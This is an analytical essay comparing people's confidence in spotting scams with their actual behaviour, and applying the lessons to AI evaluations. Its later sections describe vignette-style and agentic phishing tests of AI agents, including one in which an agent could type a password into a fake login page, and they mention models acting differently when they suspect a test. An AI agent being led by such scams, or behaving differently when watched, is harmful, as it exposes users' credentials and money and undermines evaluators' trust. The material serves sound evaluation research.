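# Do people who say they would spot a scam spot one, and what does the answer mean for testing AI models with hypothetical scenarios?

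## What would show that someone can spot a scam?

A scam is a deception that gets its target to hand over money, personal data or access to an account. Most people believe they would recognize one. *2025 Scam Landscape* (Salmi, 2025) gives a typical figure from a survey by the security company F-Secure, in which 69% of respondents thought they knew how to spot an online scam. Of those, 43% had still fallen victim within the past year. Salmi, who works for F-Secure, calls this an overconfidence effect.

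The figure raises the more general question of how far people's statements about themselves predict what they do. Survey researchers have studied this in areas far from fraud, and it now matters in practice for AI models too. Developers often test a model by describing a situation and asking what it would do. The same model may later work as an agent, a program that reads email, fills in forms and makes payments on a user's behalf. A good answer in the test is reassuring only if models that answer well also act well.

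### What the 43% leaves out

F-Secure's *Digital Perception-Reality Gap Report* (2025) draws on a January 2025 online survey of 9,000 people aged 18 to 74, 1,000 in each of nine countries, who reported their own confidence and whether they had fallen victim. The headline omits the victimization rate among the 31% who did not claim they could recognize a scam. A rate of 60% would mean that confident people fell victim less often, while a rate of 20% would support Salmi's claim that "the more confident consumers feel, the more vulnerable they become".

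The missing rate can be roughly estimated from the same survey, in which 48% of all respondents were victims. Confident victims make up 0.69 × 0.43, or about 30% of the sample, so the remaining 18% must come from the 31% who were not confident, a rate near 59%. This is a guess, because the two figures may not come from the same question (the 48% covers "cyber crime", including malware and harassment, while the 43% refers to scams). A year later, F-Secure's *Scam Intelligence & Impacts Report 2026* (2026), with 10,000 respondents, made the comparison directly. Of the people who believed they could recognize scams, 19% had fallen victim, against 21% of those who admitted they could not. For the United States alone, *The Cost of Scams* (Salmi, 2026) gives 13% and 24%, a much larger advantage for confident people.

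It is also unclear what "victim" means here. In F-Secure's *Scam Intelligence & Impacts Report 2025* (2025), 24% of victims said that nothing had come of the incident because it was insignificant or they ignored it, and another 12% said that their security software had protected them. Only 22% had lost money. By 2026, the share of victims who had lost money had risen to 52%, which F-Secure interprets as a surge in harm. But the share of respondents who counted as victims had fallen from 48% to 19%, so about 11% of all respondents lost money in the first survey and 10% in the second. A narrower question would produce that pattern without any change in the crime. Rates also differ widely between pollsters. F-Secure's US victimization rate in early 2025 was 62%, while *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Ash, 2026) reports from a nationally representative Gallup survey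 that 6% of US adults were personally scammed in 2025.

Even if all of this were cleared up, victimization would still be a poor measure of skill, because it also depends on how many scams reach a person. Someone who catches 99 out of every 100 scams and receives one a week has a 41% chance of falling for at least one in a year (1 − 0.99^52). That is close to the F-Secure figure, yet a group of such people would be right to call themselves good at spotting scams. Someone who catches only 90 out of 100 but receives two a year has a 19% chance, despite being worse at spotting them.

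People differ in how often they encounter scams. In F-Secure's 2026 survey, 65% of 18–24-year-olds encountered scam attempts at least monthly, against 46% of those aged 65 to 74. In the United States, older adults may be the more exposed group. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) found that adults of 60 or older reported daily attempts more often than younger ones. Some people encounter no scams, so they have no chance to fail. In *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026), a survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), 86% were confident, 82% had encountered a scam in the past year and 9% had lost money or data. Han, Barnes and colleagues (2021) note in *Susceptibility to Scams in Older Black and White Adults* that one group can have more victims than another because scammers target it more, even if its members are no easier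 to fool.

Researchers also have to record people's confidence before a scam reaches them, because losing money to fraud can lower it. Fontes, Valdes and colleagues (2026), in *Confident you can detect financial fraud?*, surveyed 1,004 US adults for the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, a body for financial education. Among people who had lost money to fraud in the past year, 42% were confident that they could detect it, compared with 76% of everyone else. Since 14% of the sample reported a loss and 71% were confident, about 8% of the confident people and 28% of the rest had lost money. This gap could mean that confident people are better at spotting fraud, but everyone rated their confidence after the year in question, so the losses may have lowered the victims' ratings. Fontes and colleagues suspect that a similar effect helps explain why people who keep up with news about fraud lose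 money no less often than people who don't, since many may have started reading after the loss.

### Four measures

Researchers who want something better than past losses use four kinds of measure.

Self-reported vigilance is a person's own rating of how wary they are or how well they detect scams. Fontes and colleagues asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, their confidence in their "ability to identify a potential financial fraud" before it costs any money, and counted a 4 or 5 as confident. Other questionnaires ask about habits and beliefs. Han and colleagues used five statements, including "If a telemarketer calls me, I usually listen to what they have to say", where agreement counts toward susceptibility. Researchers disagree on which way to score confidence. The scale in *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* includes the statement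 "I am confident that I will not be scammed" and counts agreement as a sign of vulnerability.

A detection test presents messages and asks which are fraudulent. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* (Kleitman, Law and Kay, 2018) describes one with 40 items based on real emails. Some were genuine and others were phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to obtain passwords, data or money. The test needs genuine emails because a participant can catch every scam without any skill by calling every email phishing. Kleitman and colleagues also asked participants what they would do with each email (keep it, trash it or look for more information), which goes beyond detection.

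The answer to that extra question is a stated intention. Researchers usually collect stated intentions with a vignette, a short written description of a situation followed by a question about what the respondent would do or judge right. Fontes and colleagues described an investment with a guaranteed, risk-free return of 25% a year for five years and asked people whether they would invest. 63% said definitely or probably yes, and the researchers coded every yes as a failure to see the red flags. That coding is open to doubt because some respondents may have accepted the guarantee as part of the story, and investing would be sensible if the guarantee held.

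Observed behavior is what people do when a scam reaches them and nobody has asked them about scams. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* reports a field experiment in which researchers staged such a scam on older adults and scored the phone records. Of 644 participants, 106 answered or called in without voicing doubt, or gave personal information; 97 engaged but questioned whether the caller was legitimate; and 441 neither answered nor called. The score doesn't show whether people in the last group spotted the scam, because someone who never picked up may have been suspicious or may have been out.

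### Level, ranking and effect

Whether a stated choice (what a person or model says it would do) predicts behavior depends on what one wants to predict. Suppose a company describes a phishing email to the staff of four departments and asks whether they would click the link. Months later, it sends them the email unannounced. The email has two versions, one with a one-hour deadline. The numbers in this example are invented.

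| Department | Say they would click, no deadline | Say they would click, deadline | Click, no deadline | Click, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 11% | 14% | 25% |
| B | 5% | 16% | 27% | 36% |
| C | 7% | 17% | 19% | 29% |
| D | 10% | 20% | 32% | 42% |
| Average | 6% | 16% | 23% | 33% |

Level prediction means predicting how often an act occurs. The vignette fails badly at this, since 6% of staff say they would click but 23% do. Survey methodologists use the term "hypothetical bias" for this kind of systematic gap between hypothetical choices and choices with real consequences.

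Ranking prediction means predicting who does it more. The vignette correctly ranks A lowest and D highest but swaps B and C, so it orders five of the six pairs correctly. A company that could afford to train only one department would pick the right one using this ranking.

Effect prediction means predicting which features of a situation raise or lower the rate. The deadline adds 10 percentage points to the stated rate and 10 to the observed rate, so a company that wanted to know whether deadlines are dangerous could have learned it from the vignette alone. (In points, that is. As a ratio the stated rate goes up 2.7 times and the observed rate 1.4 times, so even a correct effect is correct only on a given scale.)

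The three can also differ in real data. In the survey by Fontes and colleagues, 74% of people earning over $100,000 accepted the fraudulent investment in the vignette, against 58% of those earning under $50,000. But 10% of the higher earners reported losing money to fraud, against 19% of the lower earners. This isn't a clean test, because the vignette concerns one type of fraud while the losses cover all types, and the groups may also differ in their exposure to fraud. Still, the vignette would have led to the wrong prediction about which group loses money more often.

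### One email, two tests of a model

A vignette evaluation describes a situation to an AI model and scores its answer, but the model takes no action. An agentic evaluation gives the model a task and tools, usually in a simulated environment, and scores its actions.

A phishing email in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) can serve for both. It appears to share a colleague's project timeline, but the link leads to a copy of a Microsoft 365 login form. The link's address contains the company's name and the word "sharepoint", but the last part, which determines who controls the site, belongs to an attacker.

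In the vignette version, the evaluator puts the email, including the address, in a prompt and then asks the model whether it would enter the user's password, check with the user first, or refuse. The model replies once, and the evaluator compares the reply with the right option.

1Password, a maker of password managers, built the agentic version. A simulated user asks the model to open a document that a colleague shared. The model has simulated email, a browser, a password vault and a form-filling tool, and no one mentions security. The evaluator checks whether the model warned the user, whether it refused, and whether it typed the password into the fake page. The vignette's question already identifies the decision about the password, but the agent has to notice that there is one before it submits the form. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when agents should ask permission,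 includes this difference by design. Models are shown a proposed action when they are asked to judge it, but not when they get the same scenario as a task with tools.

Models can be given a similar detection test, called explicit assessment, which asks them directly whether a message or website is a scam. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ScamWorld* with rebuilt scam websites, asking agents to look around and "tell me whether it is legitimate or a scam". Separately, they gave the agents ordinary errands on the same sites. They counted an agent as deceived on an errand if it took the final step, such as a payment, regardless of what it wrote to the user about it. They made sure that a warning sign appeared before that step, because an agent cannot detect fraud that the page does not show.

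Some tests have features of both forms. In *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026), the model receives an email and an instruction to act as an inbox assistant. It picks an action from a list and may draft a reply, but no link opens and no reply goes out. This is a vignette evaluation by the definition above, though a realistic one. Its "detection rate" is the share of phishing emails that the model reports, archives, ignores or unsubscribes from, so a model that archives a phishing email because it seems dull counts as detecting it. Tan and colleagues score compliance with the malicious request separately.

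### How far a model resembles a respondent

Explicit assessment is analogous to a detection test, a vignette evaluation to a stated intention, and an agentic evaluation to observed behavior, but the analogy has limits.

The obvious worry about asking people a hypothetical question is that a wrong answer costs them nothing, while falling for a real scam costs them money. A model has no money to lose in either kind of test. The passwords in 1Password's vault are fake, and in real use the user would bear the loss. So if a model answers one way and acts another, the missing stakes probably don't explain the difference, and we have to look at other ways the tests differ, including evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

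Researchers can also rerun a model as often as they like. A person who has been through a staged scam brings that experience to the next one, but a model can start again from the same state. Pochampally put each scenario to each model five times, and the share of scenarios with five identical answers ranged from 52.6% to 93.6% depending on the model, so for some models a single run is weak evidence for any claim about level. Reruns also make effects easier to measure. For example, one of Pochampally's pairs of scenarios changes only whether a file goes to the trash, where the user can restore it, or is permanently deleted, and researchers can compare how often a single model acts in each version. But a claim about ranking needs many models, and rerunning the ten that Pochampally tested doesn't add any.

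Finally, a model's developer may have trained it on similar questions. Phishing quizzes and advice on reading web addresses are common online, and later models may also train on the scenarios and scoring system that 1Password has published. People take phishing courses at work, but nobody has studied more than a small fraction of the available quizzes. A model's correct answer to a vignette may depend heavily on familiarity with that kind of question, which an agent isn't asked in the middle of a task.

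## Does confidence match skill when people are told to look for scams?

A detection test gives confident people a fair chance to show that their confidence is justified. They know that some of the messages are fraudulent, no scammer is hurrying them, and they are asked directly about the deception a scammer would want them to overlook. In *The design of phishing studies*, a role-play experiment with 117 participants, people who knew that the researchers were interested in phishing were better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones. So if confidence is a poor guide to skill in these tests, we shouldn't expect it to be a better guide when a scam arrives unannounced.

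### Skill and suspicion

The percentage of correct answers depends on both how well a person can tell scams from genuine messages and how readily they call a message a scam. Signal detection theory separates the two. In this model, every message arouses some suspicion, and the reader calls it a scam if the suspicion exceeds a personal threshold. Scams arouse more suspicion on average, but some genuine messages arouse more than some scams do, so any threshold will let some scams through or catch some genuine messages.

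Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance in standard deviations between a person's average suspicion of scams and of genuine messages. Researchers calculate it as z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of scams that the person calls scams and F is the share of genuine messages that they call scams. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). Bias is the position of the threshold, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. It is negative for someone who tends to call messages scams and positive for someone who tends to call them genuine.

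Suppose Ana labels 84% of scams and 50% of genuine messages as scams, while Ben labels 50% of scams and 16% of genuine messages as scams. Both have a sensitivity of 1, and both get 67% right on a test with as many scams as genuine messages. But Ana's c is −0.5 and Ben's is 0.5, and Ben misses about three times as many scams as Ana.

Canfield et al. (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, used this method to measure how well people detect phishing separately from how they act on it. Participants reviewed an invented office worker's inbox, which held 19 phishing and 19 genuine emails. In the detection task, they said whether each email was phishing. In the behavior task, they chose what to do with it, such as clicking the link, replying, deleting it or reporting it as spam. These choices were still stated intentions, since nothing happened to anyone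 who chose to click. People behaved cautiously, but they detected phishing so poorly that they remained vulnerable.

More confident participants were better at telling scams from genuine emails (higher sensitivity), but they were also more willing to treat emails as genuine (higher bias), which makes people miss more scams. For example, someone with a sensitivity of 1.2 and a bias of 0.1 catches 69% of scams, while a less skilled but warier person, with a sensitivity of 1 and a bias of −0.25, catches 77%. A confident person can therefore be better at judging emails and still fall for more scams, which may be part of why surveys disagree about whether confident people are victims more often.

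### Calibration and resolution

Confidence can match skill in more than one way. People are well calibrated if about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels of confidence. They have good resolution if they are right more often when they are more confident. The three invented people below each judge 40 messages and get 28 right.

| Person | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibration score (0 is perfect) | Resolution score (higher is better) |
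|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 70% on all 40 | 28 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | 50% on 20, 90% on 20 | 14 of 20, 14 of 20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Emi | 50% on 20, 90% on 20 | 10 of 20, 18 of 20 | 0 | 0.04 |

The calibration score is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. The resolution score is the average squared gap between accuracy at each level and accuracy overall.

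Carla is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, meaning that she knows how often she is right but can't tell which 12 answers are wrong. Dev's confidence also averages 70%, so he looks well calibrated, but he is right no more often when he says 90% than when he says 50%. If Emi and Dev each asked a colleague to check the 20 messages they were least sure about, Emi's colleague would find 10 of her 12 mistakes and Dev's would find 6 of his.

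A 2019 analysis of confidence on the 38-email test combined data from 152 people in the original study and 98 who had agreed to run monitoring software on their home computers. After each email, participants rated their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Average confidence was 85%, and average accuracy was 67%. The researchers described calibration as reasonable because the average calibration score was 0.08, but that description seems too favorable given that participants were overconfident by 18 percentage points on average.

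Resolution was worse, at 0.03. With 38 emails and six bands of confidence, someone whose confidence was unrelated to whether they were right could easily score 0.02 or 0.03 by luck, so the typical participant's ratings contained very little information about which answers were wrong. Participants also averaged 0.26 on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). That is slightly worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by saying "50%" every time.

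People were overconfident mostly about phishing emails. When they were 90–99% confident in their judgment of one, they were right only 56% of the time, though they did better when they said they were completely certain. The share of participants who recognized a phishing email ranged from 15% to 85% depending on the email, but average confidence stayed between 80% and 90% for each one, which suggests that convincing fakes didn't feel harder to judge than obvious ones.

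Wang, Li and Rao (2016), in *Overconfidence in Phishing Email Detection*, found much the same gap in a larger sample. They gave 600 US internet users 16 emails each, drawn at random from a pool of 50. Average confidence was 81%, but accuracy was again 67%. When participants estimated their overall score at the end, however, their average estimate was 68%, almost exactly right. Wang and colleagues cite an older explanation that people estimate a total by thinking about how hard the whole test was, not by adding up how sure they felt about each answer.

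I wouldn't make too much of the similarity between that 68% and Dev's 70%. Individual estimates missed the actual score in both directions, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, and the errors happened to cancel out.

Wang and colleagues found that spending longer on the emails was associated with higher accuracy and, to a smaller extent, higher confidence. Familiarity with the company named in an email was associated with higher confidence but had no significant relationship with accuracy. This is a problem because scammers can choose which company to impersonate. In *Email fraud*, where participants averaged 68% and nobody got every email right, the most convincing phishing emails had a consistent design and claimed to come from well-known companies such as PayPal.

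### Training and caution

In three experiments, teaching people to spot scams raised their confidence but not their ability to tell scams from genuine messages. If confidence followed skill, the training should have raised both.

Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023), in *Can you spot a scam?*, showed 1,000 people in Kenya two blocks of text messages, each with four scams and two official messages. The messages were copies of real ones, chosen because they were hard to classify. In the first block, participants were right 71% of the time and rated their confidence at 4.23 out of 5. Half of them then read tips like those banks publish, with warnings about signs such as spelling mistakes, unknown senders and requests for a PIN. In the second block, the tips raised recognition of scams by 8 percentage points and lowered recognition of genuine messages by 9. Confidence rose by about a tenth of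 a point.

In *Spot the Scam*, Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026) tested 106 students from the University of California, Los Angeles, aged 18 to 34, and 108 older adults from a recruitment website, aged 54 to 81, online. Everyone judged 24 emails, half of them scams, and later judged 24 new ones. In between, one group read about the common features of scam emails, another read about these features and then had to click on them in three examples, and a control group got no instruction. The group that clicked on the features became better at recognizing scams and worse at recognizing genuine emails, by similar amounts.

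Signal detection makes the two results easy to compare. In the table, sensitivity and bias come from group averages, so they are approximate.

| Group | Scams called scams | Genuine messages called scams | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubilay and colleagues, no tips | 69% | 29% | 1.05 | 0.03 |
| Kubilay and colleagues, tips | 77% | 38% | 1.04 | −0.22 |
| Alberts and colleagues, before interactive lesson | 70% | 41% | 0.75 | −0.15 |
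| Alberts and colleagues, after interactive lesson | 81% | 54% | 0.78 | −0.49 |

Sensitivity barely changed in either experiment. People lowered their threshold and called more items scams, whether or not they were. Alberts and colleagues, who calculated both measures for each participant, also found no change in sensitivity and a shift in bias from −0.16 to −0.52. Reading alone also made people more suspicious, but by less.

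The lesson also changed resolution for genuine emails. After it, people in the interactive group were more often wrong about these emails when they were more confident, whereas before it they had been more often right. For scams, higher confidence still went with being right. We would expect this pattern if the training mainly made people surer of the answer "scam".

The Nigerian experiment is harder to interpret. Byrne, Putman and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud*, brought 780 people, mostly small business owners, into a laboratory and asked them to judge 20 fictional messages, half of them fraudulent. Before the task, some participants saw a general warning, some learned seven signs of fraud, and some learned the signs with examples, in a session of up to 25 minutes. Neither the warning nor the lessons improved accuracy. Both groups that learned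 the signs were 3–5% more confident than the control group, and those who learned them without examples also reported more trust in digital financial services.

With the full lesson, recognition of fraud rose by about 3 percentage points and recognition of genuine messages fell by 5. This is the same pattern as in Kenya, but the first change was not statistically significant and the second was only marginally so. The experiment was too small to reliably detect changes of this size, so it can't rule out a modest shift toward caution or a modest gain in skill. It does show that people can feel more able without measurably improving. The training also taught people the signs of fraud, though knowing them was apparently not enough to sort the messages better. In a quiz four weeks later, the three trained groups answered about 15% more questions about those signs correctly than the control group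 did.

Kubilay and colleagues paid half of their participants for each correct answer, to check whether people made mistakes because they had little reason to try hard. The payment made no difference to accuracy, with or without the tips. It was only 10 Kenyan shillings, or about 9 US cents, so this doesn't settle what people would do with their savings at risk, but it does suggest that ordinary carelessness isn't the main reason for the errors.

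A better explanation, at least for part of the Kenyan result, is that real companies write messages that look like scams. Two of the four official messages contained a feature that the tips warned about. The tips made people worse at recognizing those two as real and had no clear effect on the others. Paying more attention to such features would not help people tell real messages from scams if banks and scammers both use them.

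Alberts and colleagues think more caution is worth having anyway, and compare it to airport security, where searching an extra bag does much less harm than missing a weapon. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, also concluded that changing people's bias has a greater net benefit than raising their sensitivity. But half of the emails in the UCLA test were scams. If only 10 of every 1,000 emails in an inbox were scams, and the interactive lesson had the same effect there, a person would catch about one more scam and reject about 129 more genuine emails for every 1,000 received. The real harm is probably smaller, because people presumably don't distrust their own inboxes as much as they distrust a scam test. It also depends on what they do with a suspicious email, since calling the bank to check is little trouble once a month but too much several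 times a day.

### Picking the better judge

Even if people are overconfident and learn little from their tips, the more confident ones might still be better at spotting scams. Using confidence to predict who is more skilled is ranking prediction, and an employer would need it to decide whom to trust with the company's payments.

Before their test, Wang and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "I can recognize phishing emails". The correlation between their answers and their accuracy was 0.16. If both measures follow a bell curve, the person who claims more skill in a random pair will be the better judge about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People's average confidence during the test predicted accuracy slightly better, with a correlation of 0.27 (about 59% of pairs). Their estimates of their own scores afterwards predicted it no better than their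 initial claims. In Kenya, the correlation between confidence during the first block and accuracy was 0.18.

These correlations somewhat understate the true relationship, because a short test measures skill badly. In Wang and colleagues' 16-email test, luck alone would produce roughly 60% of the observed variation in scores. Self-rated ability explained 2.5% of all the variation, which would still be only about 6% of the part that isn't luck.

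Alberts and colleagues asked a similar question at the start of their study, and the answers did not significantly improve their predictions of who would judge the emails correctly. Older adults were more confident than younger ones, but the two groups had about the same sensitivity. In Kenya, more than half of the participants said they had been victims of a scam at some point, and they did no better on the test than the others and were no less confident.

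When people know what to look for, their general claims to be good at spotting scams are almost useless for predicting how accurate they will be, and only slightly more useful for predicting whether they will do better than someone else. Confidence in a particular answer is a bit more useful, mainly when the person is completely certain.

All of this assumes that the test measures the skill that matters, and there is little evidence for that. Monitoring software on 98 participants' own computers allowed a comparison with their test results. People with better resolution were less likely to have malicious files on their computers (a correlation of −0.27), while calibration showed no such relationship. But 84 of the 93 people with usable data had at least one malicious file, so only nine had none, and this was one of many comparisons. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*,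 had already compared the same panel's detection performance with the computer records and found no relationship with malicious software, web addresses or files. This may be because the records are a poor measure of falling for phishing. People who had installed more software were more likely to have a malicious file, and such files can come with free games as well as emails.

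## Does claimed vigilance predict behavior when a scam arrives unannounced?

Staged scams give better evidence of how people behave than malicious files on their computers do. In a few of these experiments, researchers also asked participants how wary they were, so we can check those claims against what participants did.

### The Retirement Protection Task Force

*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* describes the fullest example, an experiment that researchers at Rush University in Chicago ran with the FINRA Investor Education Foundation in late 2021. The 644 participants belonged to a long-running study of aging and had already answered its questions about scams, so the experiment couldn't have changed their answers. The researchers then staged a scam without warning them. An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers planned to explain it to everyone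 afterwards.

The researchers invented a government agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, which supposedly handled files essential to people's Social Security (public pension) and Medicare (public health insurance). In October and again in November, they mailed every participant a warning about a possible breach of their account, with a phone number and a website for confirming their details. They also emailed it to the 223 participants whose email addresses they had. A live agent tried to phone each participant twice. The agent told those who answered about suspicious activity on their account and asked whether a requested change was legitimate.

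Only eight people clicked the link in the email. The website had 246 visits, but the researchers could identify only visitors who typed in a code from the letter, so they matched just 20 participants to visits. The researchers therefore based their results on the phone calls.

| Outcome by phone | People | Share of all 644 | Mean scam score (higher is less wary) | Said they had been fraud victims |
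|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never answered or called in | 441 | 68.5% | 2.17 | 8.5% |
| Talked to the agent, with doubts | 97 | 15.1% | 2.25 | 12.6% |
| Complied | 106 | 16.4% | 2.55 | 6.7% |

Only 203 participants talked to the agent, and 106 of them (52%) complied, a much higher rate than the 16.4% for the whole sample. The 52% may not apply to the other 441, since people who pick up unknown calls could be more trusting than people who don't. But we can't assume that the 441 were being careful, because 14% of them had dementia, the same share as among the compliers and well above the 4% among the skeptics.

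"Complied" is also a loose label. The researchers called it "conversion" and counted anyone who talked to the agent without voicing doubt or who confirmed that they had not changed their account, name or address. Someone who said "No, I haven't moved" and hung up could count. About 12% of the 644 shared personal information, and close to 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Among the 203 who talked to the agent, those shares are roughly 38% and 15%, so the compliance rate could be anywhere from 15% to 52%, depending on which act counts as complying.

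A real scammer might have fooled more participants. People counted as skeptical if they asked what the task force was, and they would have had less reason to ask about an agency they had heard of. The agent also put less pressure on them than scammers usually do. These rates would not carry over to the general public, because the participants were 86 years old on average and most were women with a college-level education.

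### How many people comply

The scam score in the table comes from the same five-statement questionnaire that Han and colleagues used. Participants rate each statement from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and lower scores indicate more wariness. The overall average was 2.2, so participants generally described themselves as wary. The compliers did too, with an average of 2.55. If their scores followed a bell curve with the group's standard deviation of 0.8, only about 4% of them scored above 4. Someone who had seen only the questionnaires would have expected the call to fail with almost everyone.

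Still, this doesn't cleanly test whether people can predict how often they would comply, because the questionnaire didn't ask for a prediction. Someone who says they rarely listen to telemarketers hasn't estimated their chance of complying with a call from the government, so there is no predicted rate to compare with the 52%.

The PHishing Internet Task, in which researchers send simulated phishing emails to people at home, comes closer to testing this. In *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails*, 100 young and 58 older internet users received one such email a day for 21 days. They knew a browser plugin was tracking their internet use, but not that the study was about phishing. During that time, 43% clicked on a link at least once. At the end, the participants read 21 other phishing emails and rated how likely they would be to click on each. TED's *Why we fall for phishing emails and how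 we can protect ourselves* contrasts their low ratings with the 43% who had clicked.

The contrast between what people said and what they did is weaker than it looks. If everyone were equally likely to click, a 43% chance of clicking at least once in 21 emails would require only a 2.6% chance for each email (1 − 0.974^21 ≈ 0.43). People who looked at each email and said they were very unlikely to click would be right nearly every time. The average chance per email would be higher if a few people did most of the clicking, but the fair comparison would still be between the average stated likelihood and the share of emails that people clicked on. Participants also gave these ratings after three weeks of phishing emails, by which time the young participants had started to click less.

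Clicks are an imperfect measure of deception. *Understanding Influences on SMS Phishing Detection*, by Timko, Hernandez Castillo and Rahman, describes an earlier field test in which researchers sent fake text messages to 265 people and judged that up to 17% could have become victims. Some participants knew the message was fraudulent but responded out of curiosity, which was still risky because any reply shows a scammer that the number is in use.

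Stated and observed behavior can be compared on the same scale for software updates, which often fix security holes. In *Asking for a Friend* (2018), Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues showed each of 2,092 survey respondents one of 11 real update messages and asked how soon they would install the update. They compared the answers with the security company Symantec's installation logs for the same updates on 517,932 computers. The median respondent said "within a week", but the median computer got the update within a few weeks. Respondents who had to advise a friend typically recommended updating immediately.

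Part of the gap between the survey and the logs may come from how the researchers measured time. Respondents said how soon they would act after seeing the message, while the logged delay started when the company released the update. A person who first saw the message ten days after the release and clicked "install" at once would look slow in the logs. The logs are also older, from 2009 to 2013, while the survey is from 2018. The gap between the two groups of respondents has neither problem, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two questions. It suggests that people don't fully expect to do what they know they should.

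On average, people describe themselves as safer than they turn out to be, but these experiments don't give a reliable figure for the size of the gap.

### Who complies

A questionnaire that is wrong about how many people comply can still be useful if people who sound less wary are more likely to comply. In the Rush experiment, compliers sounded slightly less wary than skeptics, scoring 0.31 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.58).

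If we picked one complier and one skeptic at random and guessed that the one with the higher score was the complier, we would be right about 61% of the time. This assumes that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference between two people picked this way then has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √2, or 1.13, and the average difference of 0.31 is 0.27 times that. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 51% and 70%, so the questionnaire might be anywhere from almost useless to fairly helpful.

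Suppose a bank used the scores to split the 203 people who talked to the agent into a warier half and a less wary half. On the same assumptions, about 45% of the warier half would have complied, compared with about 60% of the less wary half. If the bank warned only the less wary half, it would miss 45 of the 106 people who complied.

A test of financial knowledge distinguished compliers from skeptics about as well. Compliers answered 73% of the questions correctly and skeptics 80%. By the same method, these scores would identify the complier in about 62% of pairs. When the researchers left out people with dementia, the difference in knowledge was no longer statistically significant, but compliers still had the least wary scores.

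The scam questionnaire may have succeeded partly because some of its statements described almost exactly the situation that participants later faced. The statements cover listening to telemarketers, answering calls from unidentified callers, and beliefs about fraud, and the staged scam was a phone call from a stranger. "I would recognize a scam" is a different kind of claim, and there is less reason to expect it to predict who complies.

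In *Spear-phishing in the wild*, Memon, Nov and Halevi (2015) tested something closer to that claim. They sent employees a spear-phishing email, which uses personal information about its target, and compared the responses with the employees' estimates of their own vulnerability. Those who considered themselves more vulnerable were less likely to fall for it, so training only those employees would have missed the people more likely to be deceived.

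At least two explanations are plausible. People who feel vulnerable may take more care, which makes their prediction less likely to come true. Or the same trait may raise both confidence and risk. Of the factors that Memon and colleagues measured, conscientiousness was most strongly related to falling for the email. A conscientious employee might deal promptly with anything that looks like a work task and also believe, with some justification, that they are careful.

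Ranking the age groups by their self-ratings would also have put them in the wrong order. In the 21-day experiment, older women were the most susceptible group, yet older participants rated their own likelihood of clicking lower than young participants rated theirs.

#### What skill adds

Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, measured both people's skill at spotting phishing emails and their behavior when such emails arrived. Comparing the two shows how well self-ratings could predict behavior if they matched skill perfectly. The researchers told 182 adults aged 18 to 90 that the study was about how well they "understand themselves and others". They sent two simulated phishing emails a day to each person's personal inbox for 30 days. Later, in the laboratory, the participants rated 40 emails, half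 of them phishing, from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious".

People who were better at telling the two kinds of email apart tended to be less susceptible at home, but the correlation was only −0.21. In a random pair, the more skilled person would be the less susceptible one about 57% of the time. The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger, because the home measure was crude. People got one point for ever opening a simulated email, one for ever clicking a link and one for ever submitting information. Opening one email therefore counted the same as opening all 60, and people got a point for opening an email even if they didn't fall for it.

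People's claims to recognize phishing had a correlation of 0.16 with their accuracy, as reported earlier, and skill had a correlation of −0.21 with susceptibility. If confident people were safer only because they were more skilled, confidence and susceptibility would have a correlation of about −0.03 (0.16 × −0.21), and the more confident of two people would be the less susceptible one about 51% of the time. This is only a rough estimate, because the figures come from different samples and tests. But it suggests that when self-reports do predict who complies, they do so mostly because they reflect something other than skill, such as the habit of answering unknown calls.

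On age, the laboratory test matched behavior at home better than self-ratings did. Older participants were worse at telling phishing from safe emails, and they were also more susceptible at home. (In the UCLA experiment on scam training, older and younger adults had about the same skill, so the age difference in the laboratory may depend on the test or the sample.) Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also found that older people with poorer working memory who carried APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, did especially badly in both settings. That result only just reached statistical significance in each setting, and working memory was one of several abilities they examined, so the result needs replication.

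#### What people report about their past

Asking people whether they had been defrauded before, a seemingly more objective way to find out who is at risk, did not separate skeptics from compliers in the Rush experiment. As the table shows, skeptics were more likely to report past fraud (12 people against 7), but the difference was not statistically significant. Some victims may have learned to be suspicious. Some compliers may have been victims without realizing it, which is presumably more common among people who don't notice scams.

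DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents*, compared people's own reports of fraud with official records. They surveyed 934 people, with an average age of 75, whom law enforcement had identified as victims of mass-marketing scams. The US Postal Inspection Service supplied the number of times each had been a victim of mail fraud in 2022 and 2023. The researchers then looked for characteristics associated with more incidents, first using the self-reports and then using the records.

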